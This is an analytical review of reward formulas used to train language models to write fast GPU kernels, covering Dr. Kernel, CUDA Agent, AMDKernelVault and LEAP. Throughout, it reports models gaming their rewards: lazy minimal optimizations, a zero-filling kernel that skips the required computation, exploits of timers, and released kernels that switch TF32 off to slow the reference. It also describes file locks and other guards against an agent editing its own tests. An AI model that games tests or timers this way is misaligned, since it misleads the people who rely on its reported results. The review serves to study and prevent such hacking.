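The first formula gives a model little reason to attempt harder optimizations. A kernel with a 1.05× speedup earns 2.05, and one with a 1.2× speedup earns 2.20. If the 1.05× kernel works 90% of the time, the 1.2× kernel has to work 84% of the time to earn the same average reward. A model that has to rewrite or fuse the slow operations will usually succeed less often than that.

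AutoTriton has the same problem. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 30.6% of its Level 2 answers beat PyTorch, but only 9.2% reached 1.2×.

### Rewarding the share of GPU time

Liu and colleagues first suspected that unstable training caused the plateau. In large training runs, one program generates the answers and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The team discarded any answer whose average probability per token differed by more than 0.1% between the two programs, or that had an extreme mismatch on a single token. This made training more stable but didn't raise the plateau in fast_1.2.

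They then changed the reward for a correct kernel:

reward = 1 + speedup (capped at 3) + share

Share is the time spent in the generated kernels divided by the program's total GPU time. The new term adds 0.86 to the reward for the well-fused answer and almost nothing for the lazy one.

The team also added a filter that discards most lazy answers before the model trains on them:

probability of keeping an answer = (share − 0.3) / 0.1, limited to the range from 0 to 1

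The filter drops every answer with a share below 0.3 and keeps every answer with a share above 0.4. At 0.35, it keeps half of the answers. The paper doesn't say what happens to incorrect kernels, but the filter presumably keeps them, since otherwise the model would have few failures to learn from.

A worked example shows why the new term may not be enough by itself. Suppose that a group of 16 contains eight lazy kernels at 1.05× with a share near zero, one thorough kernel at 1.3× with a share of 0.85, and seven failures. If the trainer computes the advantages before it applies the filter, the final-turn values are:

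| Reward | Each of the eight lazy kernels | Thorough kernel | Each of the seven failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formula | +0.94 | +1.21 | −1.25 |
| With the share term | +0.88 | +2.06 | −1.30 |
| With the share term and the filter | dropped | +2.06 | −1.30 |

The share term makes the thorough kernel's advantage 70% larger, but all eight lazy kernels still get a positive advantage. The filter removes their influence without discouraging them, because a dropped answer has no effect on the model.

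Adding the share term and the filter raised fast_1.2 substantially and made training more stable. Replacing the gradual filter with a hard cutoff at 0.3 gave worse results, though still better than training without the share term and the filter. The gradual filter may do better because a model that is just starting to write larger kernels needs to learn from some borderline ones. These comparisons appear to rest on one run each, so the difference between the two filters is less certain than the gain from using either.

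### When slow kernels outscore fast ones

Liu and colleagues argue that because the share can't exceed 1, "the speedup term naturally dominates", which prevents the model from earning reward by covering more of the runtime with inefficient code. The numbers don't bear this out:

| Program | Speedup | Share | First formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 1.05× | 0.00 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
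| Thorough but slow | 0.5× | 0.90 | 1.50 | 2.40 |
| All Triton, very slow | 0.1× | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.10 |
| Thorough and fast | 1.3× | 0.85 | 2.30 | 3.15 |

A correct program written entirely in Triton has a share of 1, so it scores 2 plus its speedup. It outscores the lazy program even at a tenth of PyTorch's speed.

The claim does hold in a narrower sense, because deliberately slowing down a given kernel doesn't normally pay. Let the reference take 1 millisecond, the generated kernels g and the remaining PyTorch operations r. Below the cap:

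reward = 1 + 1/(g + r) + g/(g + r) = 1 + (1 + g)/(g + r)

When r is below 1, this falls as g grows. With r = 0.4, doubling g from 0.6 to 1.2 raises the share from 0.60 to 0.75 but cuts the speedup from 1× to 0.63×, so the reward drops from 2.60 to 2.38. Slowing a kernel down raises the reward only above the 3× cap, where the lost speed doesn't reduce it.

Rewarding slow but thorough kernels is probably useful during training, because a model is unlikely to write a fast convolution before it can write a slow one. Under the first formula, moving from the lazy program to a half-speed Triton version of the expensive operations lowers the reward from 2.05 to 1.50, so training discourages the attempt. Under the revised formula, the same change raises the reward to 2.40. Further speed still counts in full, so reaching 1.3× at about the same share would add another 0.8.

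The formula is a faulty measure of finished kernels, since anyone who wants to run the program would choose 1.05× over 0.5×. This would matter most if the model got stuck writing slow, thorough kernels, but the paper suggests that it didn't. During training, the model tried to write convolutions in Triton but couldn't match cuDNN, Nvidia's tuned library for them. It settled on fusing the operations around the convolutions, and even the answer with a runtime share of 86.15% leaves a convolution to PyTorch.

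The filter has a less obvious weakness. It depends only on the share of runtime, and a slow kernel has a larger share than a fast one. In a task where PyTorch spends 0.9 milliseconds on a convolution and 0.1 on an addition, the model might write a kernel only for the addition. A good kernel also takes 0.1 milliseconds, so its share is 10% and the filter drops the answer. A bad kernel that takes 0.6 milliseconds has a share of 40%, so the filter keeps it. The formula ranks the two answers correctly, with rewards of 2.10 and 2.07, but the model learns only from the worse one.

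Liu and colleagues don't report that their model exploited this, and the rise in fast_1.2 suggests that it wasn't common. One remedy would be to calculate the share from the reference's runtime, as the fraction spent on the operations that the model replaced. The addition would then count for 10% however slow the model's kernel was. This share would be harder to measure for fused kernels, because the evaluation program would have to work out which operations each one replaced.

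Other projects restrict leftover PyTorch operations instead of rewarding share of runtime. *MusaCoder* (2026), a project for the Chinese chip company Moore Threads, profiles each program and gives a reward of −1 if PyTorch performs any real computation, the same as for code that doesn't compile. This rules out lazy optimization, but also Dr. Kernel's well-fused answer.

The agent in *iCoder-27B* tried such a ban on every task, but the ban rejected valid KernelBench answers with real speedups. The agent then kept it only for tasks whose instructions forbid PyTorch operations. For KernelBench, which permits them, Dr. Kernel's share term is a reasonable compromise because it still encourages the model to work on the slowest parts of the program.

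### Results

The team first fine-tuned its models on 8,000 conversations in which GPT-5 wrote a Triton kernel and revised it over five turns. Reinforcement learning then ran for 300 steps on tasks from cudaLLM, an earlier kernel-writing project, and not on KernelBench. The table gives the percentage of Level 2 answers that were correct and beat each baseline, with hacks counted as incorrect:

| Model | Eager: fast_1 | Eager: fast_1.2 | torch.compile: fast_1 | torch.compile: fast_1.2 |
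|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 30.6 | 9.2 | – | – |
| Dr. Kernel 8B, fine-tuning only | 8.8 | 5.6 | – | – |
| Dr. Kernel 8B | 46.0 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| Dr. Kernel 14B | 49.2 | 25.6 | 23.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 46.7 | 28.6 | 22.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 3.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's fast_1.2 from 5.6% to 20.0%, so the model learned more than lazy tricks. That gain comes from all of the training, not the share term alone. Lazy optimization was still common after training, when 26.0% of the model's answers ran at between 1× and 1.2× PyTorch's speed, up from 3.2% before.

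Most of the larger speedups disappear when torch.compile is the baseline. The 14B model's fast_1.2 falls from 25.6% to 1.9%, and none of its Level 2 answers reaches 1.5×. This is probably because the compiler already fuses the light operations around a convolution, as the share term trained the model to do. GPT-5 and Claude also lose most of their larger speedups, so the drop isn't specific to Dr. Kernel. But the reward measured speed against eager mode, so training did little to favor improvements that a compiler would miss.

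The extra turns helped the model tune its kernels. For one layer normalization, the 14B model fused the operations into a single kernel in the first turn and reached 1.04×. In the second turn, it let the program choose among several block sizes and other settings, which raised the speedup to 1.21×. It refined those choices in the third turn and reached 1.45×. When the team allowed more than three turns, the model's fast_1.2 on Level 2 rose to 31.6%, above GPT-5's 28.6%, but GPT-5 had at most three turns.

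*AdaExplore* (Du, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test on an older Nvidia A6000 GPU, with one pass per task for each model. Dr. Kernel reached a 1.2× speedup on 14% of Level 2 tasks, compared with 7% for AutoTriton and 19% for GPT-5.

*KernelZero* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8B model is correct on 73.0% of Level 2 tasks but only 34.4% of Level 1 tasks. A likely reason is that the model can usually leave the hardest operation in a Level 2 task to PyTorch, while a Level 1 task often has nothing it can leave to PyTorch.

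### Reuse in daVinci-kernel

Liu and colleagues presented Dr. Kernel at ICML 2026. The environment and training code are public on GitHub as hkust-nlp's *KernelGYM*, which links to the models and data. *daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reuses Dr. Kernel's revised formula, filter and fine-tuning data, and adds a library of optimization techniques that the model writes and consults on later tasks.

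They also reproduced Dr. Kernel, with much smaller gains at 1.2×. These are the Level 2 results before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model and source | fast_1 | fast_1.2 | Between 1× and 1.2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Liu and colleagues | 8.8 → 46.0 | 5.6 → 20.0 | 3.2 → 26.0 |
| 8B, Fu and colleagues | 11.8 → 26.8 | 8.6 → 9.4 | 3.2 → 17.4 |
| 14B, Fu and colleagues | 20.9 → 58.5 | 12.4 → 18.1 | 8.5 → 40.4 |

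In the 8B reproduction, nearly all of the additional kernels that beat PyTorch did so by less than 20%, which is the pattern the share term and the filter were supposed to prevent. These results make the original fast_1.2 gain look less dependable, although a reproduction can fail for reasons unrelated to the reward, and the 14B model did better on Level 1 than in the original paper.

With its library of techniques, daVinci-kernel reached a fast_1.2 of 22.1% with 8 billion parameters and 27.1% with 14 billion. Several of the techniques the model wrote down involve leaving convolutions and matrix multiplications to Nvidia's libraries and fusing the lighter operations that follow. This is further evidence that the revised formula doesn't keep models writing their own slow convolutions, although a technique had to produce a measured speedup to enter the library, regardless of its share of GPU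 time.

One of daVinci-kernel's showcase results passes both the launch check and the filter without doing the computation the task describes. The task is the one behind CUDA-L1's 120× speedup, and its correct output is always zero. The model's solution therefore skips the computation and launches a Triton kernel that fills the output with zeros. Fu and colleagues present this solution as a 2.0× success. Its output is correct for every input, and the zero-filling kernel accounts for practically all of the GPU time, so the solution scores about 4.0 out of a maximum of 5 under the revised formula.

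## CUDA Agent: four fixed scores in place of speedup

CUDA Agent, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, came out at the end of February 2026, a few weeks after Dr. Kernel. It builds on ByteDance's Seed1.6, a far larger model with 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. It also works more like a programmer. Kevin and Dr. Kernel write a complete program in each of a few turns, while CUDA Agent edits files, runs shell commands, and compiles, tests and times its code, for up to 150 turns per task in training. The whole session then earns one of four scores:

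- incorrect: −1
- correct: 1
- correct, with a runtime more than 5% below eager mode's: 2
- correct, with a runtime more than 5% below both eager mode's and torch.compile's: 3

A kernel meets the 5% condition if it takes less than 95% of the baseline's time, which is a speedup of more than 1/0.95, or about 1.053×. If a task takes 2 milliseconds in eager mode and 1.6 with torch.compile, the scores are:

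| Kernel's time | Speedup over eager | Speedup over torch.compile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 ms | 1.03× | 0.82× | 1 |
| 1.70 ms | 1.18× | 0.94× | 2 |
| 1.55 ms | 1.29× | 1.03× | 2 |
| 1.50 ms | 1.33× | 1.07× | 3 |
| 0.10 ms | 20× | 16× | 3 |

torch.compile is sometimes slower than eager mode, such as on some short operations. In those cases, a kernel that beats eager mode by 5% also beats torch.compile by at least 5%, so the score jumps from 1 to 3.

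### Outliers and easy tasks

Dai and colleagues give two reasons for not rewarding speedup directly, as Kevin and CUDA-L1 did. Outliers dominate a raw speedup reward, and because tasks vary widely in difficulty, it favours those that are easy to accelerate. For example, on the diagonal-matrix task, where CUDA-L1 reached 64×, CUDA Agent's kernel uses the same shortcut and runs 73 times as fast as torch.compile. On a block from ResNet, an image classifier, several careful optimizations together gave 3.6×. Raw speedup would reward the diagonal-matrix kernel about 20 times as much, while the fixed scores give both kernels a 3.

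This problem is worse for CUDA Agent than for the projects that train with GRPO. Because GRPO normalizes rewards within each task, a task with speedups around 70× has no more influence than one with speedups around 1.1×. CUDA Agent instead uses PPO, which compares each reward with the critic's estimate and does not put different tasks on the same scale.

The critic is also sensitive to outliers because it learns by minimizing squared error. If it predicts a reward of 2 and the kernel earns 73, the squared error is 5,041. With the fixed scores, an estimate within their range can be off by at most 4, so the squared error is at most 16. A poor critic does a lot of damage here because the reward arrives only at the end of a session of up to 128,000 tokens. With the team's settings, the reward's direct influence shrinks by 5% with each token further back and is below 1% after about 90 tokens,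 so the model learns about its earlier decisions almost entirely through the critic.

### torch.compile as a baseline for the reward

Kevin, CUDA-L1 and Dr. Kernel used eager mode as the baseline in their rewards, so a model could earn reward for light fusions that torch.compile usually makes too. Under CUDA Agent's formula, an answer that only matches the compiler's fusions typically scores 2, and the model has to find something better than those fusions to score 3.

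The score for beating eager mode gives the model an intermediate goal. Before training, Seed1.6 beat torch.compile on only 16% of KernelBench's Level 2 tasks and 2% of Level 3 tasks, so a reward given only for beating torch.compile would have been rare on hard tasks. TVM, a compiler that searches for fast code, was an even stronger baseline, but Dai and colleagues judged it too slow to tune and too complex to deploy in a training run with thousands of attempts.

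### The comparison with raw speedup

To test the fixed scores, the team trained another version of the model with this reward:

- correct kernel: reward = torch.compile's time / kernel's time
- incorrect kernel: reward = −1

The results on KernelBench's 250 tasks, with three other models for comparison, were:

| Model | Correct | Faster than eager | Faster than torch.compile | Mean speedup over torch.compile |
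|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6, before training | 74.0% | 43.6% | 27.2% | 0.69× |
| Trained on raw speedup | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.25× |
| Trained on fixed scores (CUDA Agent) | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.11× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 90.4% | 66.4% | 1.46× |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 1.42× |

The means are geometric and cover only correct kernels. All the models used the same tools, and the fastest correct kernel from each session counts, even if the model later replaced it.

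(The paper's abstract gives slightly different shares of tasks faster than torch.compile: 100%, 100% and 92% on the three levels. The results table has 97%, 100% and 90%, and only these add up to the overall 96.8%.)

The model learned to write correct kernels with either reward, and the number of tasks it got right differed by only five. The difference in speed was much larger. The model trained on fixed scores beat torch.compile on 242 tasks, while the other beat it on 151, even though its reward was its speedup over torch.compile.

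Part of the explanation may be how the two rewards treat risk. Suppose that the model has a correct kernel that matches torch.compile and clearly beats eager mode. It scores 2 under the fixed scores and 1 under raw speedup. The model could submit a more ambitious version instead, which scores −1 if it fails. The ambitious version has to work at least this often to be worth submitting:

| Speedup of the ambitious version over torch.compile | Raw speedup | Fixed scores |
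|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 95% | 75% |
| 1.5× | 80% | 75% |
| 2× | 67% | 75% |
| 5× | 33% | 75% |

Fixed scores make a small improvement worth more risk and a large one worth less. That fits the higher share of kernels that beat torch.compile, but it doesn't explain why the mean speedup was also higher. (The agent can test a new version before submitting it, so the real risks are smaller than in this example.)

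A less stable critic could explain both results. Training was fragile in general. The team's first attempt collapsed after 17 steps, and removing the preparatory stage for either the model or the critic cut the share of kernels faster than torch.compile to about 50%. If rare rewards of 20 or 70 disrupted training, capping the speedup at 3 might have worked as well as replacing it with fixed scores.

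The comparison can't settle this because the two rewards differ in several ways at once. The fixed scores have an upper limit, come in steps, include eager mode as a second baseline and put a larger gap between a wrong kernel and a slow correct one. The team didn't test a capped speedup, a logarithm of the speedup, or fixed scores with only one baseline. Both versions used torch.compile in the reward, so the experiment also doesn't measure how much that harder baseline helped.

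Dai and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars. A difference of 91 tasks is far too large to come from a few lucky kernels, but it could depend on how one training run went. No other group appears to have repeated the comparison, which would be expensive. Dai's team used 128 Nvidia H20 GPUs just to test and time kernels.

Several later projects limited the influence of outliers but kept a continuous speed reward. *MusaCoder* clips the speedup and treats an implausibly high one as a failure. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) takes the logarithm of the speedup and gives no additional reward above 16×. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu and colleagues reuse CUDA Agent's training tasks but reward speed with a capped logarithmic term. These choices suggest that other researchers accepted the argument about outliers more readily than the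 fixed scores.

### No reward beyond 5%

Once a kernel is more than 5% faster than both baselines, making it faster does not raise the reward. Further optimization can even lower the expected reward if it risks breaking a kernel that already scores 3. One would therefore expect the model to look for the easiest 5% speedup and stop there.

A threshold also makes small timing errors matter. Suppose the measured ratio of the two runtimes has a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A kernel that really takes 97% of torch.compile's time will then appear to take less than 95% in about one measurement out of six, and each such error raises its score from 2 to 3. Dai and colleagues reduce this risk by training only on tasks that take between 1 and 100 milliseconds in eager mode. A 5% gain over eager mode is then at least 0.05 milliseconds, well above the few microseconds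 needed to launch a kernel.

Large timing errors do less harm than under an uncapped reward, because a false 18× speedup scores no more than a real 1.06× speedup. But a hack that fakes only a 1.06× speedup also gets the maximum score, the same as the best kernel.

It is unlikely that most of the model's kernels stopped just past the 5% threshold, though some may well have. The model's mean speedup over torch.compile was 2.11×. If half of its correct kernels had stopped at 1.06×, the other half would have needed a geometric mean of 4.2×. On Level 2, where the mean was 2.80×, the other half would have needed 7.4×.

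One reason is the instructions, which call the 5% a minimum and tell the model to keep going until it finds no further improvement, with "the faster, the better!" as the goal. They suggest spending one or two rounds on reaching the minimum and another three to five on making the kernel as fast as possible. The evaluation picks the fastest kernel of the session, so extra rounds can only help the reported result. But the instructions can't explain the gap between the two rewards unless the raw-speedup model received different ones.

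Another reason is that some optimizations only produce large speedups. One Level 2 task multiplies a 1,024 × 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of weights, halves the result, adds up each row and scales the sums. CUDA Agent's solution adds up the weights first, then multiplies each input row by a single column of sums. This cuts about 137 billion arithmetic operations to about 84 million and gave a 24× speedup over torch.compile. A model looking for a 5% speedup gets the full 24× if it finds this shortcut. Such speedups depend on wasteful reference code, so they indicate good algebra more than an ability to beat a compiler on well-written programs.

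### Protecting the tests from an agent with a shell

A model that only returns code can cheat only when the evaluation program runs that code. An agent with a shell could also edit the test itself. Dai and colleagues therefore added five protections outside the reward formula:

- File permissions prevent the agent from changing the scripts that test and time its kernels.
- While the generated program runs, the environment blocks calls to PyTorch's ready-made functions in torch.nn.functional.
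- The test compares outputs on five random inputs, as KernelBench does.
- The timer synchronizes the GPU, warms it up and averages repeated measurements.
- The agent has no web search or other way to look up solutions.

The ban on ready-made functions is more reliable than Kevin's search for forbidden words because it works whatever name the code uses for the function. It also allows more use of libraries. CUDA Agent may call Nvidia's cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and must use cuDNN for convolutions, so it doesn't have to compete with cuDNN as Kevin did. Its speedups are therefore for programs that combine custom kernels with library calls.

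The instructions go further than the block and forbid every PyTorch operation in the new model's code except tensor creation. The environment evidently doesn't enforce this fully, because the ResNet answer that the paper presents as a success uses PyTorch to compute a reciprocal square root and multiply tensors when preparing the convolution weights. Those operations take little time, but the same gap might allow slower ones, such as matrix multiplication.

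Synchronizing the whole GPU makes the timer wait for every stream, which would stop CUDA-L1's most damaging exploit. The team also removed training tasks whose output is constant or hardly changes with the input, so the model couldn't learn to skip the computation as CUDA-L1 did on the task whose answer is always zero.

Dai and colleagues don't describe any exploits by their own model, and they didn't train a version without the protections. It is therefore unclear how much hacking the protections prevented and how much the model never tried.

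### A precision setting in the released kernels

Dai and colleagues released the 6,000 training tasks and the agent's working directory, but their project page lists no model weights. Outsiders can inspect the kernels in a public archive of results, which revealed a problem that locked files can't prevent.

The problem concerns TF32, a mode in which recent Nvidia GPUs multiply 32-bit floating-point numbers faster but less precisely. The ResNet answer turns TF32 on when it starts and off when it finishes. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in at least nine of ten Level 1 results they sampled from the archive. They classify it as an exploit because it puts a reference that runs afterwards without TF32 at a disadvantage.

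The project's rules permit turning TF32 on, since the instructions recommend lower precision where appropriate and the correctness test allows errors of about 1%. Turning it off again is harder to justify. PyTorch normally leaves TF32 on for convolutions, so if the timing script runs the reference later in the same process, the reference's convolutions will be slower than usual. The code can do this without access to the protected scripts because it changes a setting in the running program.

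The effect on the results could be large. Zhang and colleagues, who didn't retest CUDA Agent, estimate that TF32 makes the PyTorch reference more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of KernelBench's tasks, mostly those dominated by matrix multiplication. On such a task, a plain cuBLAS call with TF32 could beat a full-precision reference by far more than 5% and score 3 without a better kernel design. TF32 makes no difference on a task such as ReLU. The diagonal-matrix kernel would still be about nine times as fast as the reference even if TF32 made the reference eight times as fast, the top of the range that Zhang and colleagues give for matrix multiplication.

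TF32 may also account for part of the 91-task difference between the two rewards. Both versions of the model could have used the setting, but if only the version trained on fixed scores learned to use it routinely, some of its lead would come from lower precision. Retiming both versions' kernels against a reference with TF32 turned on would show how much of the lead remains.

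## AMDKernelVault and LEAP: credit for compiling, a logarithmic speed term and ranking

CUDA Agent's fixed scores limit the effect of outliers, but they give no reward for speed beyond a 5% gain. In September 2026, researchers at the chipmaker AMD published AMDKernelVault, which caps the speed reward much later, at four times the reference's speed. The project is mainly a collection of about 100,000 kernels for AMD's chips, written in Triton and in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. To show that the collection is useful, Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Dr. Kernel) trained Qwen3-8B on it, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model first and then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

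- code that compiles: 0.4
- correct output: another 1.0
- speed: up to another 1.5, calculated as 0.375 × (log₂ speedup)²

Code that compiles but returns wrong results earns 0.4, a correct kernel at the reference's speed earns 1.4, and the maximum is 2.9. One of the team's examples, a softmax kernel that runs at 2.17×, earns 1.87.

### A speed reward that starts flat

The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so it is 0 at 1×, 1 at 2× and 2 at 4×. Squaring it changes the shape of the curve considerably. The table compares it with a plain logarithm and a straight line, both scaled to reach 1.5 at 4×:

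| Speedup | AMDKernelVault | Plain logarithm | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05× | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1.2× | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.5× | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 2× | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3× | 0.94 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 4× or more | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Timing noise does the most damage near 1×, because many correct kernels run at about the reference's speed. A plain logarithm is steepest there, while the squared version is flat. If the timer overstates the speed of a 1× kernel by 5%, the squared version raises the reward by only 0.002. At 3×, however, the same error adds about 0.09, compared with 0.05 under the plain logarithm.

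The flat start also removes most of the reward for small real gains. A minimally optimized kernel at 1.05× earns 1.40 in total and a thoroughly optimized one at 1.3× earns 1.45, so the reward gives little incentive for the harder optimization unless it can get close to 2×. The curve is almost a straight line from 2× to 4×, so the cap, rather than the logarithm, limits outliers.

The formula applies only to speedups of at least 1×, so correct kernels at 0.1× and 1× presumably both get a reward of 1.4. Without that condition, squaring would make negative logarithms positive, and a kernel running at a quarter of the reference's speed would get the full 1.5.

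The best evidence for logarithmic rewards comes from DRTriton, which used a plain logarithm of the speedup. Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several speed rewards and tested it on KernelBench's Level 1. With the logarithm, 42.3% of its kernels were correct and 18.6% beat PyTorch, compared with 32.0% and 3.1% with raw speedup. The fourth root of the speedup, which also flattens out at high speeds, came second with 38.1% and 14.4%. The logarithm may have done so well because a small model writes many slow kernels, and a logarithm rewards the step from 0.1× to 0.2× as much as the step from 1× to 2×. AMDKernelVault's curve gives nothing for the first of those steps, so DRTriton's result doesn't carry over to it.

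### Why AMD kept the credit for compiling

Baronio and colleagues dropped compile credit from Kevin's reward because the model increasingly wrote code that compiled but wasn't correct. The AMD team started with a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, which is a quarter the size of Kevin's base model, QwQ-32B. Even after fine-tuning, AMD's model solved only 4.3% of the tasks in TritonBench-G, the set of real GitHub kernels, on its first attempt. Its training tasks also got harder, progressing from 5,300 standalone kernels to fused and multi-file ones.

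Liu and colleagues calculate that if 6% of attempts succeed, a pass-or-fail reward would leave about 61% of groups of eight attempts without a success. Tehrani and colleagues, who give zero reward for any failure, avoided this problem by starting from GPT-5.

AMD's chips do not make compile credit necessary. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a 14-billion-parameter model that earns a positive reward only for correct kernels, with the speedup capped at 3×.

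AMD's compile credit is 29% of what a correct kernel at 1× earns and 14% of the maximum. Without a figure for Kevin's compile credit, the two projects' shares can't be compared, but how the trainer handles the credit probably matters more. Liu and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. If seven attempts in a group of eight earn nothing, the eighth gets an advantage of 0.35 for compiling only, or 1.23 for a correct kernel at 1×. Dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, would give √7, or 2.65, in both cases.

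The credit for compiling also loses its effect as the model improves. If a group of eight has one correct kernel at 1×, four that only compile and three that fail completely, the four that only compile get an advantage of +0.03. If the group has two correct kernels and two complete failures instead, the four that only compile get −0.15.

Multi-turn training weakens this ordering. For Triton, the model has three turns, and the total reward is the first turn's reward plus 0.6 times the second's and 0.36 times the third's. Code that compiles but is wrong in all three turns earns 0.78. Code that fails to compile in the first two turns but is correct in the third, with a 1× speedup, earns 0.50.

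Some projects, including *MusaCoder*, reserve positive rewards for fully correct kernels. *MusaCoder* still gives partly correct ones a graded signal. Withholding positive rewards has less effect when a trainer subtracts the group's mean reward, because only the differences between rewards then matter. Rewards of −1 and −0.5 have the same effect as 0 and 0.5, so a partly correct kernel among total failures still gets a positive advantage.

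### Did the model settle for compiling?

Liu and colleagues analyzed how sensitive training was to each part of the reward. They rate the sensitivity to compile credit as high and say the credit raised the "usable gradient mass" from near zero to about 44%. Credits of 0.2 and 0.4 both worked, though 0.4 gave a denser signal early on. The cap on the speed reward mattered little, and turning off the division by the standard deviation was critical.

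The analysis contains no benchmark scores, so it doesn't show how much the credit improved the final model. The "near zero" is also puzzling, since the team calculated that 39% of groups would contain a success even under a pass-or-fail reward. Liu and colleagues say that turning off the division prevented advantages from shrinking to about 10⁻⁸, but dividing by a small standard deviation makes advantages larger. They explain more convincingly elsewhere that the division turned tiny differences in reward into large, unstable updates, and training collapsed.

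There is better evidence on whether the model settled for code that only compiles. During the Triton training, the reward rose from about 0.19 to peaks above 1.0. Code that never does more than compile can earn at most 0.4 per turn, or 0.78 over three turns, so many of the rewarded kernels must have been correct. The benchmark results before and after reinforcement learning agree:

| Test | Compiles | Correct | Correct as a share of compiling |
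|---|---|---|---|
| TritonBench-G | 27.7% → 67.9% | 10.3% → 33.2% | 37% → 49% |
| PyTorch to HIP | 78.0% → 83.5% | 31.5% → 34.0% | 40% → 41% |
| Faster versions of HIP kernels | 86% → 90% | 70% → 84% | 81% → 93% |

The last column didn't fall, as it should have if the model had settled for code that merely compiled. On TritonBench-G, the number of tasks with code that compiled but wasn't correct doubled, from 32 to 64 out of 184. But the number with no code that compiled fell from 133 to 59, so much of the increase probably came from tasks where none of the model's code had compiled before.

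Liu and colleagues give no scores for a run without compile credit, so their results don't prove that the credit helped. They do give scores for removing two other parts of the method. Correctness on TritonBench-G fell from 33.2% to 20.1% without multi-turn training and to 8.5% without fine-tuning.

The trained model did well against much larger ones. On TritonBench-G, with three rounds of feedback each, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 29.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 15.2%. In translating PyTorch to HIP, the trained model solved 34.0% of the 200 tasks, also beating GPT-5's 24.0%. Most of its improvement there came from earlier fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added only five solved tasks.

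### LEAP: ranking attempts by how soon they pass

The designers of any fixed reward have to choose numbers such as 0.4. Li, Chen and Tang (2026) replaced these numbers with a ranking in *LEAP*. They work at Moore Threads, the company that developed MusaCoder, and published the method in August 2026 after finding that different rewards for multi-turn attempts led to very different results.

LEAP makes eight attempts at each task, and a failed attempt may get further turns to repair its code. An attempt that passes on the first turn ranks above one that passes on the second, and so on, with those that never pass at the bottom. Attempts with the same outcome tie. The reward is:

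reward = (attempts it beats − attempts that beat it) / (group size − 1)

An attempt that beats all seven others gets 1, and one that loses to all seven gets −1. With two turns, the rewards in three possible groups are:

| Passes on turn 1, passes on turn 2, failures | Turn 1 pass | Turn 2 pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | +0.57 | −0.43 | −1.00 |
| 2, 3, 3 | +0.86 | +0.14 | −0.71 |
| 1, 1, 6 | +1.00 | +0.71 | −0.29 |

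A second-turn repair therefore earns a high reward on a hard task and a lower one on an easier task, without anyone setting the values by hand.

The rewards in a group always add up to zero, so the average reward stays at zero however good the model becomes and can't show whether training is working. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the related point that GRPO trains on win rates within a group, and even amplifies them slightly, although they can't change the overall objective.

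LEAP also saves time by choosing which groups get more turns. In the best setup, only the 44% of groups in which at least half of the first attempts failed went on to a repair phase. Ranking has almost no effect in the other 56% because those groups contain only passes and failures. After GRPO's normalization, their advantages are the same as under AutoTriton's reward of 1 or 0.

Li and colleagues compared LEAP with ordinary GRPO and two multi-turn methods on KernelBench, allowing only kernels written from scratch:

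| Training method | Correct on turn 1 | Correct within three turns | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 66.0% | 75.2% | 600 s |
| MURPHY | 67.6% | 77.2% | 950 s |
| Dr. Kernel's method | 68.4% | 80.4% | 950 s |
| LEAP | 70.0% | 80.8% | 700 s |

LEAP's clearest gain over Dr. Kernel's method is that its steps took about a quarter less time. The two were about equally accurate, since LEAP's lead of 0.4 points within three turns is a single task out of 250.

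Ranking contributed little. The model solved 198 tasks within three turns with ordinary multi-turn rewards and 202 with ranking. Li and colleagues say that ranking raised accuracy on every turn, but both models solved 175 tasks on the first turn. Ranking should have helped most on that turn, since it puts first-turn passes at the top.

### What ranking does to a false timing

LEAP doesn't reward speed, so every kernel that passes on the first turn gets the same reward, whether its speedup is 2× or 18×, real or only apparent. Li and colleagues report no speedups, so it isn't known how fast LEAP's kernels are.

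The same formula could rank kernels by speed instead. The earlier Kevin example has eight correct kernels at 1×, seven failures and one kernel that appears to run at 18×. Ranking would give the outlier a reward of 1, the ordinary kernels 0.4 and the failures −0.6. After normalization, the outlier's advantage would be 1.83, compared with 3.85 under raw speedup, and the ordinary kernels would get +0.73 instead of −0.15. The outlier's advantage would be the same if it appeared to run at 1.1×, because ranking ignores the size of the speedup. But the outlier would still get the largest advantage, so training would still reinforce whatever caused the false timing.

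Ranking by speed would also exaggerate small timing errors. If all nine correct kernels ran at 1× but the timer gave each a slightly different result, the kernel with the fastest measured time would get +1 and the one with the slowest would get −0.07. AMDKernelVault's flat curve would give all nine almost the same reward. To avoid this problem, a ranking would need to treat nearly equal times as ties.

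*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a version that ranks a program's running time against a fixed leaderboard of earlier solutions instead of the rest of the group. A false timing can then earn at most the first-place reward, the same as a program that really beats every earlier solution.

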